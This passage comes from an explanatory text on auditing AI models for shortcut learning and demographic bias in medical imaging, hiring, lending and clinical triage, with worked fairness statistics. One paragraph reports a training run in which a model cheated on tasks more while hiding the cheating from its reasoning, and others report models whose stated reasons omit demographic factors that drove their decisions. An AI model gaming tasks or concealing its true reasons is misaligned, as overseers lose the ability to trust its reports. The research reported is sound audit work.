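| MSI | 100 | 100 |
| No MSI | 40 | 760 |

A network that detects MSI perfectly but cannot detect BRAF mutations directly gives every tumour in the first row a high BRAF score and every tumour in the second row a low one. It correctly classifies 100 of the 140 mutated tumours and 760 of the 860 others, for an AUC of 0.80. Within each row, however, all tumours have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, which shows that the overall AUC comes entirely from MSI.

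The real networks were less extreme, as their accuracy reportedly dropped substantially but not to chance. Even so, a network that can't separate MSI from BRAF could lead doctors to the wrong treatment, as Dawood and colleagues point out in a passage quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*.

The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, tumour grade alone. For certain tasks, the networks' accuracy was just over 80 per cent, while that of grade alone was about 75 per cent. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks added only about five percentage points to what they could have predicted from it. This comparison takes little work, and it seems a sensible first step for any auditor who has the records.

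Stratification only works for recorded cues, and splitting by several at once soon leaves too few patients in each group. A drop in performance within the groups also doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours grow into a higher grade, comparing only high-grade tumours removes some of the mutation's real effect on the tissue, so even a network that had learned only that effect would do worse.

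### When a demographic trait is the shortcut

Age, sex and race can act as shortcuts even when nobody gives them to the model, because networks can recognise them in medical images. If patients with a disease tend to be older in the training data, a network can learn to give a higher disease score to anyone who looks old. It will then tend to flag healthy older people and miss younger people who are ill. But some of these traits are also medically relevant. Breast cancer, for example, is much more common in women, so a model that ignored sex might be worse for patients.

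Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tried to determine whether models that read retinal photographs and chest X-rays use age and sex as shortcuts or rely on signs of disease that overlap with them. Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from each model's internal features, trained a new disease classifier on what remained, and measured the loss in AUC. For glaucoma, the loss was as large as 0.09 on one dataset. The classifier may have used age as a shortcut, or ageing and glaucoma may change the eye in such similar ways that removing the age direction also removes signs of glaucoma.

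To find out whether the removal had taken away a shortcut or real signs of disease, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, and repeated the removal on these pairs. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis there, so removing a shortcut based on them should not reduce the AUC, while removing real signs of disease still should. The dataset with the largest loss had only 79 pairs, too few to match by sex as well, but the loss was no longer detectable after matching by age. For glaucoma on a second dataset and for an enlarged heart on X-rays, some loss remained after matching by age and disappeared after matching by sex too, so matching by age alone would have made a sex shortcut look like a real sign of disease.

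Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all the losses, but the matched test may not be sensitive enough to establish this. When Sharma planted a real overlap between age and glaucoma in one retinal model's features, the loss among all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.125. In the matched test, the loss was only 0.007 greater than from removing random directions. That is barely above the test's stated resolution of 0.005, so it could miss a moderate overlap.

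### Retraining with more or less of the trait

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, ask a different question, namely whether a model's unequal performance depends on how strongly it encodes the trait. They count an effect of the trait as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs, with age as the trait:

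1. Add a second output that predicts age from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. Train many versions, in which the signal from the age output pushes the features to carry more information about age or less.
3. Use a linear probe to predict age from each version's features. A large average error means that the version encodes age weakly.
4. Measure how much the true positive rate and the false positive rate change with patients' age.
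5. Check whether versions that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps.

They trained 125 versions on each of three datasets. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers made a biased dataset, with a difference of 11.2 years, by dropping mostly older patients without fluid and younger patients with it. For a balanced dataset, they dropped patients so that the ages roughly matched. If the gap depends on encoding, the correlation between age error and gap should be negative:

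| Training data | Correlation between age error and gap |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) |

The results fit the expected pattern and show that finding a trait inside a model isn't enough to confirm a shortcut. Among versions that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of age after balanced training and by 47 per cent after biased training.

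The method also showed that a model for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut, and some of the retrained versions were fairer and no less accurate. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara et al., 2025) likewise compared ordinary models with ones trained on deliberately biased data, in this case for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Group accuracies shifted in a way that indicated shortcuts.

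Brown and colleagues' skin model was unfair but showed no clear shortcut. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne much more often in older people. Yet changing the age encoding did not significantly change this age gap in performance (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07). The researchers suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels or data may be worse for them. However, −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for lung fluid, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between the two conclusions.

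The test indicates whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. It is unreliable if the training signal barely changes the encoding, or if some groups are too small to measure the gap well. It also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so it gives only indirect evidence about a particular finished model.

### Whether a corrected model stays fair elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using several methods meant to remove shortcuts or improve generalisation. Models that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations they report. This does not contradict Brown and colleagues' warning about comparisons across datasets, because Yang and colleagues compared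 models trained on the same data.

Some of the methods closed the gaps almost completely on Boston patients with little loss in AUC, but the improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, five showed a negative correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere, and three showed only a weak one. For lung fluid and age, however, the correlation was 0.98.

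In one example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays showing no disease was about equally likely to call ill men and ill women healthy. On Boston patients, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men. An audit at Stanford would have found no gap between men and women, but the model would have missed more ill women than men in Boston.

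Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. Choosing the model that encoded the trait least led, on average, to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original one. They don't recommend removing every trait, though. Where sex is a real cause of a disease, they would want the model's reliance on it to match the size of that effect, which none of these tests measures.

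## Bias in language models: stated reasons, paired inputs and internal representations

Changing one detail is much easier in text than in an X-ray, because an auditor can swap the name on a résumé and leave everything else alone. Language models can also give reasons for their decisions. A lender's model may write a few paragraphs about an applicant's income and debts before it answers "approve" or "reject". Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Auditors would have much less work if they could just read it and look for mentions of race or religion.

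### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that screened résumés, using pairs that differed only in cues to race or gender, such as the candidate's name. Where interview rates differed significantly between groups, they searched the models' reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model trained to reason before answering, chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic cue for 63 résumés, with no mention of this in its reasoning.

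A model generates its reasoning word by word, like any other text, and this process doesn't require it to list everything that affects the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps. In résumé screening, a model can easily write a plausible justification for either answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how reasonable such a justification can look. Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the debts. Someone who saw only one explanation would have no reason to object to it.

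Training can make the reasoning even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The share of "shortcuts" that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Here "shortcuts" means ways of cheating on a task to get a better grade, not misleading cues in the data. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26 per cent while the related vocabulary in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The run did not concern demographic bias, but it suggests that a model penalised for mentioning race might stop mentioning it and still use it.

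### Searching for unmentioned biases

Paired tests don't depend on what a model writes about itself, but the auditor normally has to decide what to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that part too. They use "bias" for any attribute that systematically shifts decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair, and look for biases that the reasoning rarely cites. Their procedure needs only query access:

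1. **Generate candidate concepts.** Software sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as religion or formal writing. It doesn't see the audited model's answers.
2. **Make paired inputs.** For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes it. Another model rejects concepts whose versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
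3. **Drop what the model openly uses.** If the audited model already cites a concept as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its answers to the original applications, the search ignores that concept.
4. **Compare the decisions.** The audited model judges both versions, and McNemar's test, explained below, checks whether the decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other.
5. **Read the reasoning.** Another language model checks the answers in those pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30 per cent of them cite the concept, it isn't an unmentioned bias.

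The last two steps start with 20 applications from each cluster and repeat with progressively larger samples.

### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications twice, with and without a sentence saying that the applicant belongs to a religious minority:

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 640 | 40 |
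| Rejected with the sentence | 20 | 300 |

The approval rate is 68 per cent with the sentence and 66 per cent without it, a gap of 2 percentage points. The 940 applications that got the same decision both times say nothing about the direction of the effect. If the sentence made no difference, the other 60 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like tosses of a fair coin. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, McNemar's statistic is

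χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

which here is 19²/60, or about 6.0. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold of 3.84.

An auditor who tests 50 concepts needs a stricter threshold. Even if none of them had an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92 per cent, treating the tests as independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which leaves 0.1 per cent for each and raises the threshold to about 10.8. The result above is then no longer significant. With 3,000 applications and the same proportions, the changes would be 120 and 60 and the statistic would be 19.3, well above the threshold, although the gap would still be 2 points. The test indicates whether a gap is likely to be real, but the auditor has to judge separately whether it is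 large enough to matter.

Checking the results after every stage creates a similar problem, because each check is another chance for a false positive. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore require much stronger evidence in the early stages. They also stop testing concepts that have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching significance. Together, the two stopping rules reduce the number of queries by about a third.

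### What the search found in loans and hiring

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority religion, or about 92 extra approvals among 2,500 applications. Religion appeared in the reasoning in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. Five models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points. Both versions of Gemma 3 also favoured formally written applications. Formal writing could be a proxy for education or origin, though a lender might defend its use as a sign of care.

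In hiring, every gender gap the search reported favoured women, and every racial gap favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or other cues to Black identity. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish-speaking candidates by 4.0 points, although the job description stated no language preference. The search often tested several versions of a concept, such as changing pronouns or first names, so the table gives the largest gap for each model, which probably exaggerates the gaps a little.

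| Model (all 2025) | In favour of women | In favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | filtered out | 3.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | filtered out |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | filtered out |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | filtered out | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

"Filtered out" means that the model's reasoning mentioned the concept too often, so it is no evidence that the model was neutral. A dismissal also counts as a mention. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that one loan applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such remarks can remove a concept from the list even if it affected the decision, a problem that Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge.

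They also tested the search on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The search found 85 per cent of the secret biases and correctly filtered out all the open ones, but it can't find a bias that no model proposes. All the hiring tests used one software engineering job, so they don't show whether the preference for women would hold for nurses or chief executives.

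### Realistic context and instructions against bias

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks reproduced this with models from 2024 and 2025, using résumés, a simple screening task and four instructions against bias. The gaps were close to zero. They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

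Adding text from Meta's careers page raised the gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. This last condition used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone. The largest gap in interview rates was 12 points on average over the four instructions, and individual instructions gave gaps of up to 15.

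The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it, and they have no other explanation. A model can therefore pass an audit in a simplified setting and still treat groups differently once an employer adds its own text. Their setting was still simpler than real hiring, since it mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

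### Finding and editing a race or gender direction

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black people and texts about White people lie in different places on average, the line from one average to the other is a race direction. It is similar to TCAV's concept activation vector, but it comes from averages instead of a trained classifier.

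Let *r*₊ and *r*₋ be the average activations for the two groups. The researchers subtract one from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that always vary a lot don't dominate:

*d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / σ

They then scale *d* to length 1, which gives the direction *u*, and find the midpoint between the two groups along it:

*b* = ½ (*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*)

While the model reads a résumé, they move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

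*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction would be (1, 0), and the midpoint along it would be 2. An activation of (3.4, 5) would become (2, 5). The edit erases any difference between the groups in the first number but doesn't change the second, which might represent work experience.

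The researchers computed the directions from short artificial scenarios, including hiring and credit decisions, and applied them at every layer as the models processed real résumés. In four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3), the gaps always fell below 2.5 percentage points, and typically below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest drop in the smaller Gemma 3.

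Editing the direction changed the decisions, which is better evidence than a linear probe could provide. The direction might still encode other information that correlates with race in the artificial scenarios.

Another experiment makes race a more likely explanation. The researchers took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black institutions, so the college acted as a proxy for race, and deleting names would not have removed it. Editing the race direction, which the researchers had found without using colleges, greatly reduced this gap. Such editing requires access to the model's activations, which outside auditors don't have for models like GPT-4o or Claude.

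### Why résumé studies disagree

The preference for Black and female candidates is surprising given some earlier work. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100 per cent of cases. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), reviewing conflicting results in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, note that the models in that study favoured female names in only 11.1 per cent of cases.

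Wilson and Caliskan tested a different type of system, embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers. The résumés closest to the job description rank highest. Such a model doesn't write an answer or follow an instruction to screen fairly. The percentages also show how often there was an advantage, not how large it was, so an advantage in 100 per cent of cases could still be small in each one. They aren't comparable with Karvonen and Marks' 12 points.

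A model's age may also matter. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name, and ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models. Each model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, without written reasoning. The table shows the advantage of White and male names in percentage points for nine models, including all four from 2026. A negative number is an advantage for Black or female names.

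| Model | Release | White names | Male names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
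| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 186. The gap between its acceptance rates for White and Black candidates was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment measured within large American employers. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Gemma 4's small gender gap is not statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

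Gao and colleagues think the direction of the bias reversed because developers later trained models against discrimination. This is plausible, but the trend depends on a single model from 2023. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that found no significant difference in how GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 treated résumés that differed only in race or gender.

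The same model can also favour different groups in different outputs. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to offer women an interview in Gao and colleagues' test, but its salary estimates were 899 dollars higher for men in Keita and colleagues' experiment. Keita and colleagues gave 2,484 résumés to five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5, and asked each model to act as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions of the résumés received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

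But these versions differed in more than the name and pronouns, because the researchers also used different descriptions, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. When they used the same descriptions for both on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

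Some reported gaps may result from how the model was tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Having the model rank candidates instead of rating them had about as much effect as the demographic cues did.

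Paired tests and comparisons of real applicants also measure different things. Anzenberg and colleagues at the hiring software company Eightfold gave models about 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs, with the candidates' names removed. GPT-4o scored 77 per cent of Asian applicants above its cut-off, but 66 per cent of Black applicants. Real applicants differ in experience, education and other ways, so this gap can exist even if the model would treat two otherwise identical résumés alike. Eightfold's own product did better, which is a reason for some caution about how the company set up the comparison.

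A result is most useful to an auditor when it covers the particular model, prompt and type of output that an employer uses. A general finding that "language models favour women" could easily be wrong for that system.

### Teams of clinical models

In medicine too, whether a test finds bias can depend on which output it examines. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) tested OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of American physicians use every day, on 100 emergency cases with 20 demographic labels. The tool's answers were consistent across labels on triage, tests and treatment but differed sharply on mental-health screening.

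Some developers now have several models discuss a case before answering, in the hope that the group will correct individual errors. In *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether discussion also corrects bias, using five families of open-weight models, including Qwen3 and MedGemma from 2025. Each team had five copies of one model, which exchanged views in one of four arrangements. The researchers gave the teams 120 real emergency cases in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race.

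Before any discussion, changing the patient from White to Black altered the urgency rating in 6 to 11 per cent of readings. Most of these changes made the Black patient's case more urgent. For Llama, 99 changes raised the urgency and 11 lowered it. After discussion, the teams also rated Black patients' cases as more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. This small average gap comes from a minority of patients whose rating changed by at least one level.

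Every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap equalled or exceeded the gap in its members' first answers. Wang and colleagues call this amplification, but they give no significance tests, and some of the increases are tiny, such as from 0.044 to 0.047 for Qwen3. The consistent direction of the gap is much better supported. It favoured more urgent care for Black patients in 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three.

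The written reasons again did not help detect bias. In a rerun with two of the models, the team's urgency rating differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Removing every mention of race before the final step barely changed the gap, because the members had already turned race into ordinary clinical numbers, such as urgency ratings and test orders, which then acted as proxies for it. An instruction to be fair at that step didn't help either, and asking each member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

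Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each member a different version of the patient's race. This reduced the gap between members who saw a Black patient and those who saw a White one by 67 to 94 per cent when all the members could read one another's answers. It didn't work reliably when each member could read only the previous one's answer. Leaving race out of the record necessarily removes the gap, with about the same accuracy, but real medical notes may contain other clues to a patient's race.

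## Measuring differences in outcome between groups

A paired test compares two versions of a single case. To find out how a model's decisions affect different groups of real people, an auditor has to count the decisions and errors in each group. Several measures can be calculated from these counts, and the gap between groups can be small on one measure but large on another.

### One table, several measures

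Suppose a model flags people who it predicts will have some outcome, and an auditor later learns who really had it. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Outcome, not flagged | 200 | 100 |
| No outcome, flagged | 200 | 100 |
| No outcome, not flagged | 300 | 650 |

The base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 25 per cent in group B. The other measures follow from the same eight numbers:

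| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |
| True positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 150/250 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 300/500 = 60% | 150/250 = 60% |
| Accuracy | 600/1,000 = 60% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

The true positive rate is the number of correct flags divided by the number of people who have the outcome, and the positive predictive value is the number of correct flags divided by the number of people the model flagged. The two are equal here only because the model flags as many people in each group as have the outcome. If it flagged 600 people in group A and still got 300 right, the true positive rate would stay at 60 per cent and the positive predictive value would drop to 50 per cent.

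Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing groups because differences in base rates alone can produce a gap. A model that flagged nobody would be correct for 50 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B, so the model's much lower accuracy for group A does not necessarily mean that it serves that group worse.

### Five criteria

Researchers have turned these measures into criteria of fairness, each of which requires some rate to be equal across groups. Let *D* = 1 if the model flags a person, *Y* = 1 if the person has the outcome, and *S* be the model's score. The vertical bar means "among people with". The rates that must be equal are:

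- demographic parity: P(*D* = 1)
- equal opportunity: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1)
- equalized odds: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1) and P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0)
- predictive parity: P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1)
- calibration: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*), for every score *s*

| Criterion | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Does the model flag the same share of each group? | No (50% and 25%) |
| Equal opportunity | Does it flag the same share of the people who have the outcome? | Yes (60% and 60%) |
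| Equalized odds | Is that also true of the people who don't have it? | No (40% and 13.3%) |
| Predictive parity | Is a flag equally likely to be right in both groups? | Yes (60% and 60%) |
| Calibration | Does a given score mean the same probability in both groups? | Depends on the scores |

The table of flags can't settle whether the model is calibrated, because calibration concerns the scores behind the flags. Suppose the model flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the scores are as follows:

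| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 500 people, 300 with the outcome | 250 people, 150 with the outcome |
| 0.4 | 500 people, 200 with the outcome | 250 people, 100 with the outcome |
| 0 | nobody | 500 people, none with the outcome |

These scores produce the flags in the example, and they are calibrated. Whatever their group, 60 per cent of people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, and 40 per cent of people with a score of 0.4 do. But someone who sees only the flags loses this information. Among people without a flag, 40 per cent of group A and 13.3 per cent of group B have the outcome, so the absence of a flag indicates a different probability of the outcome in each group, even though a flag indicates the same probability in both.

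Different criteria matter to different people. An investigator with a list of flagged people doesn't know who is guilty and wants every flag to be equally reliable, which is predictive parity. Someone who knows they are innocent cares about the chance that the model flags them anyway. This is the false positive rate, one of the rates that equalized odds compares between groups.

Demographic parity is the only one of the five criteria that an auditor can check without knowing who actually had the outcome. This makes it practical, but it also means that it doesn't measure how accurate the decisions are. An employer could meet it by interviewing the best 250 applicants from group A and a random 250 from group B. A perfectly accurate model would fail it in the example, because it would flag 50 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. When base rates differ between groups, no model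 can meet all five criteria at once.

### When a flag helps and when it hurts

Suppose the model predicts benefit fraud and the people it flags are investigated. It flags 200 of the 500 honest people in group A, but only 100 of the 750 in group B. An honest person in group A is therefore three times as likely to be investigated, even though the model catches 60 per cent of the fraudsters in both groups. Lighthouse Reports made this kind of comparison between wrongful flags among women and men in Sweden.

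Now suppose the outcome is doing a job well and a flag leads to an interview. The model fails to flag 40 per cent of the good candidates in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But 40 per cent of the unsuitable candidates in group A get an interview, compared with 13.3 per cent in group B. With the same numbers as before, the gap in false positive rates now favours group A.

Many flags can both help and burden the people flagged. A flag from a medical model, for example, may lead to early treatment or an unnecessary biopsy. An auditor therefore has to find out what happens to people after they are flagged before deciding which error matters most.

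The choice also affects the impact ratio, because a selection rate is the share of people who get the *favourable* decision. In the hiring example, the selection rates are 50 per cent for group A and 25 per cent for group B, so group B's impact ratio is 25/50 = 0.50. In the fraud example, the favourable decision is to be left alone, so the rates are 50 per cent for group A and 75 per cent for group B. Group A is now the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 50/75 = 0.67.

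### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for impact ratios comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

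The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines give the example of an employer that hires 60 per cent of White applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios of the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is exactly at the limit, which counts as passing.

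If the ratio is below 0.80, the employer should usually produce evidence that its selection procedure is valid, such as data showing that test scores predict job performance. A low ratio doesn't establish that the employer broke the law. The guidelines treat a gap in selection rates as a reason to investigate further and don't require demographic parity as such.

The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose an employer hires 20 per cent of its male applicants and 20 of its 100 female applicants, for a ratio of 1. A recruiting campaign then brings in 100 more women, of whom the employer hires 10. It now hires 30 women instead of 20, but their selection rate has dropped to 15 per cent and the ratio to 0.75. Under the guidelines, a low ratio may not count if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

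Under another provision, agencies normally look at the whole hiring process first, and examine its separate steps only if the overall result shows adverse impact. Suppose a screening model passes 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then hire 20 per cent of the men who pass and 28 per cent of the women who pass. Overall, the employer hires 8.0 per cent of men and 7.8 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.98, so in most cases nobody would have to examine the model.

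### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

The impact ratio does not reflect the number of people it is based on. According to DCI Consulting (2010), analysts most often address this with either the two-standard-deviation test, also called the *Z* test, or Fisher's exact test. Both compare two separate groups of people, unlike McNemar's test, which requires two versions of each case.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the selection rates of two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, and let *p* be the selection rate for both groups together. The test statistic is

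*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 48 of 80 White applicants (60 per cent) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30 per cent). The impact ratio is 0.50. For the test, the overall rate is 60/120 = 0.50, the denominator is √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/80 + 1/40)] = 0.097, and *z* is 0.30/0.097 = 3.1. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Both methods therefore indicate a problem.

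They disagree in two of the EEOC's other examples. The *z* values here are additions, and so are the group sizes in the last row, because the EEOC gives only the percentages:

| Selected | Rates | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 and 12 of 40 | 60% and 30% | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 16 of 80 and 3 of 20 | 20% and 15% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 960 of 1,000 and 900 of 1,000 | 96% and 90% | 0.94 | 5.3 |

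In the second row, the ratio is below 0.80 but the gap is far from statistically significant. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the rates would have been 20 per cent for Black applicants and 18.75 per cent for White applicants, reversing the gap. The EEOC would not assume adverse impact here unless the pattern continued over time.

When numbers are small, selection rates often violate the four-fifths rule by chance. If everyone in two groups of 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of selection, the lower observed rate will be less than four fifths of the higher one more than half the time.

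The *Z* test is an approximation, and a bad one when an employer selects very few people. Fisher's exact test handles these cases by counting the possible selections. Suppose an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from these 30, and 16,245 of them include at most one woman. An employer who chose at random would therefore pick one woman or none 59 per cent of the time.

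The last row of the table shows the opposite disagreement. In the EEOC's hypothetical example, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 4 per cent of non-Hispanic White people and 10 per cent of Hispanic people. The impact ratio of 0.94 passes easily because almost everyone in both groups gets through. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the EEOC would treat this as adverse impact because the gap is both statistically and practically significant.

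As with McNemar's test, significance depends heavily on the number of people. With the same rates of 96 and 90 per cent but only 100 people per group, *z* would be 1.7, which is not significant. The gap would become significant at about 140 people per group. Even a trivial gap can be statistically significant if the groups are large enough, so the guidelines also require practical significance.

The EEOC says it prefers the four-fifths rule as the main measure because a significance test often misses a large, real difference when there are few selections. If an employer's underlying selection rates are 30 and 15 per cent and each group has 30 applicants, the *Z* test will detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. It seems best to report the rates, the group sizes, the ratio and the test result together, since any one alone can mislead.

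### Where the law calls for such comparisons

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact, where a practice that appears neutral excludes one group and is unrelated to the job. Under the rules Congress passed in 1991, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how these requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

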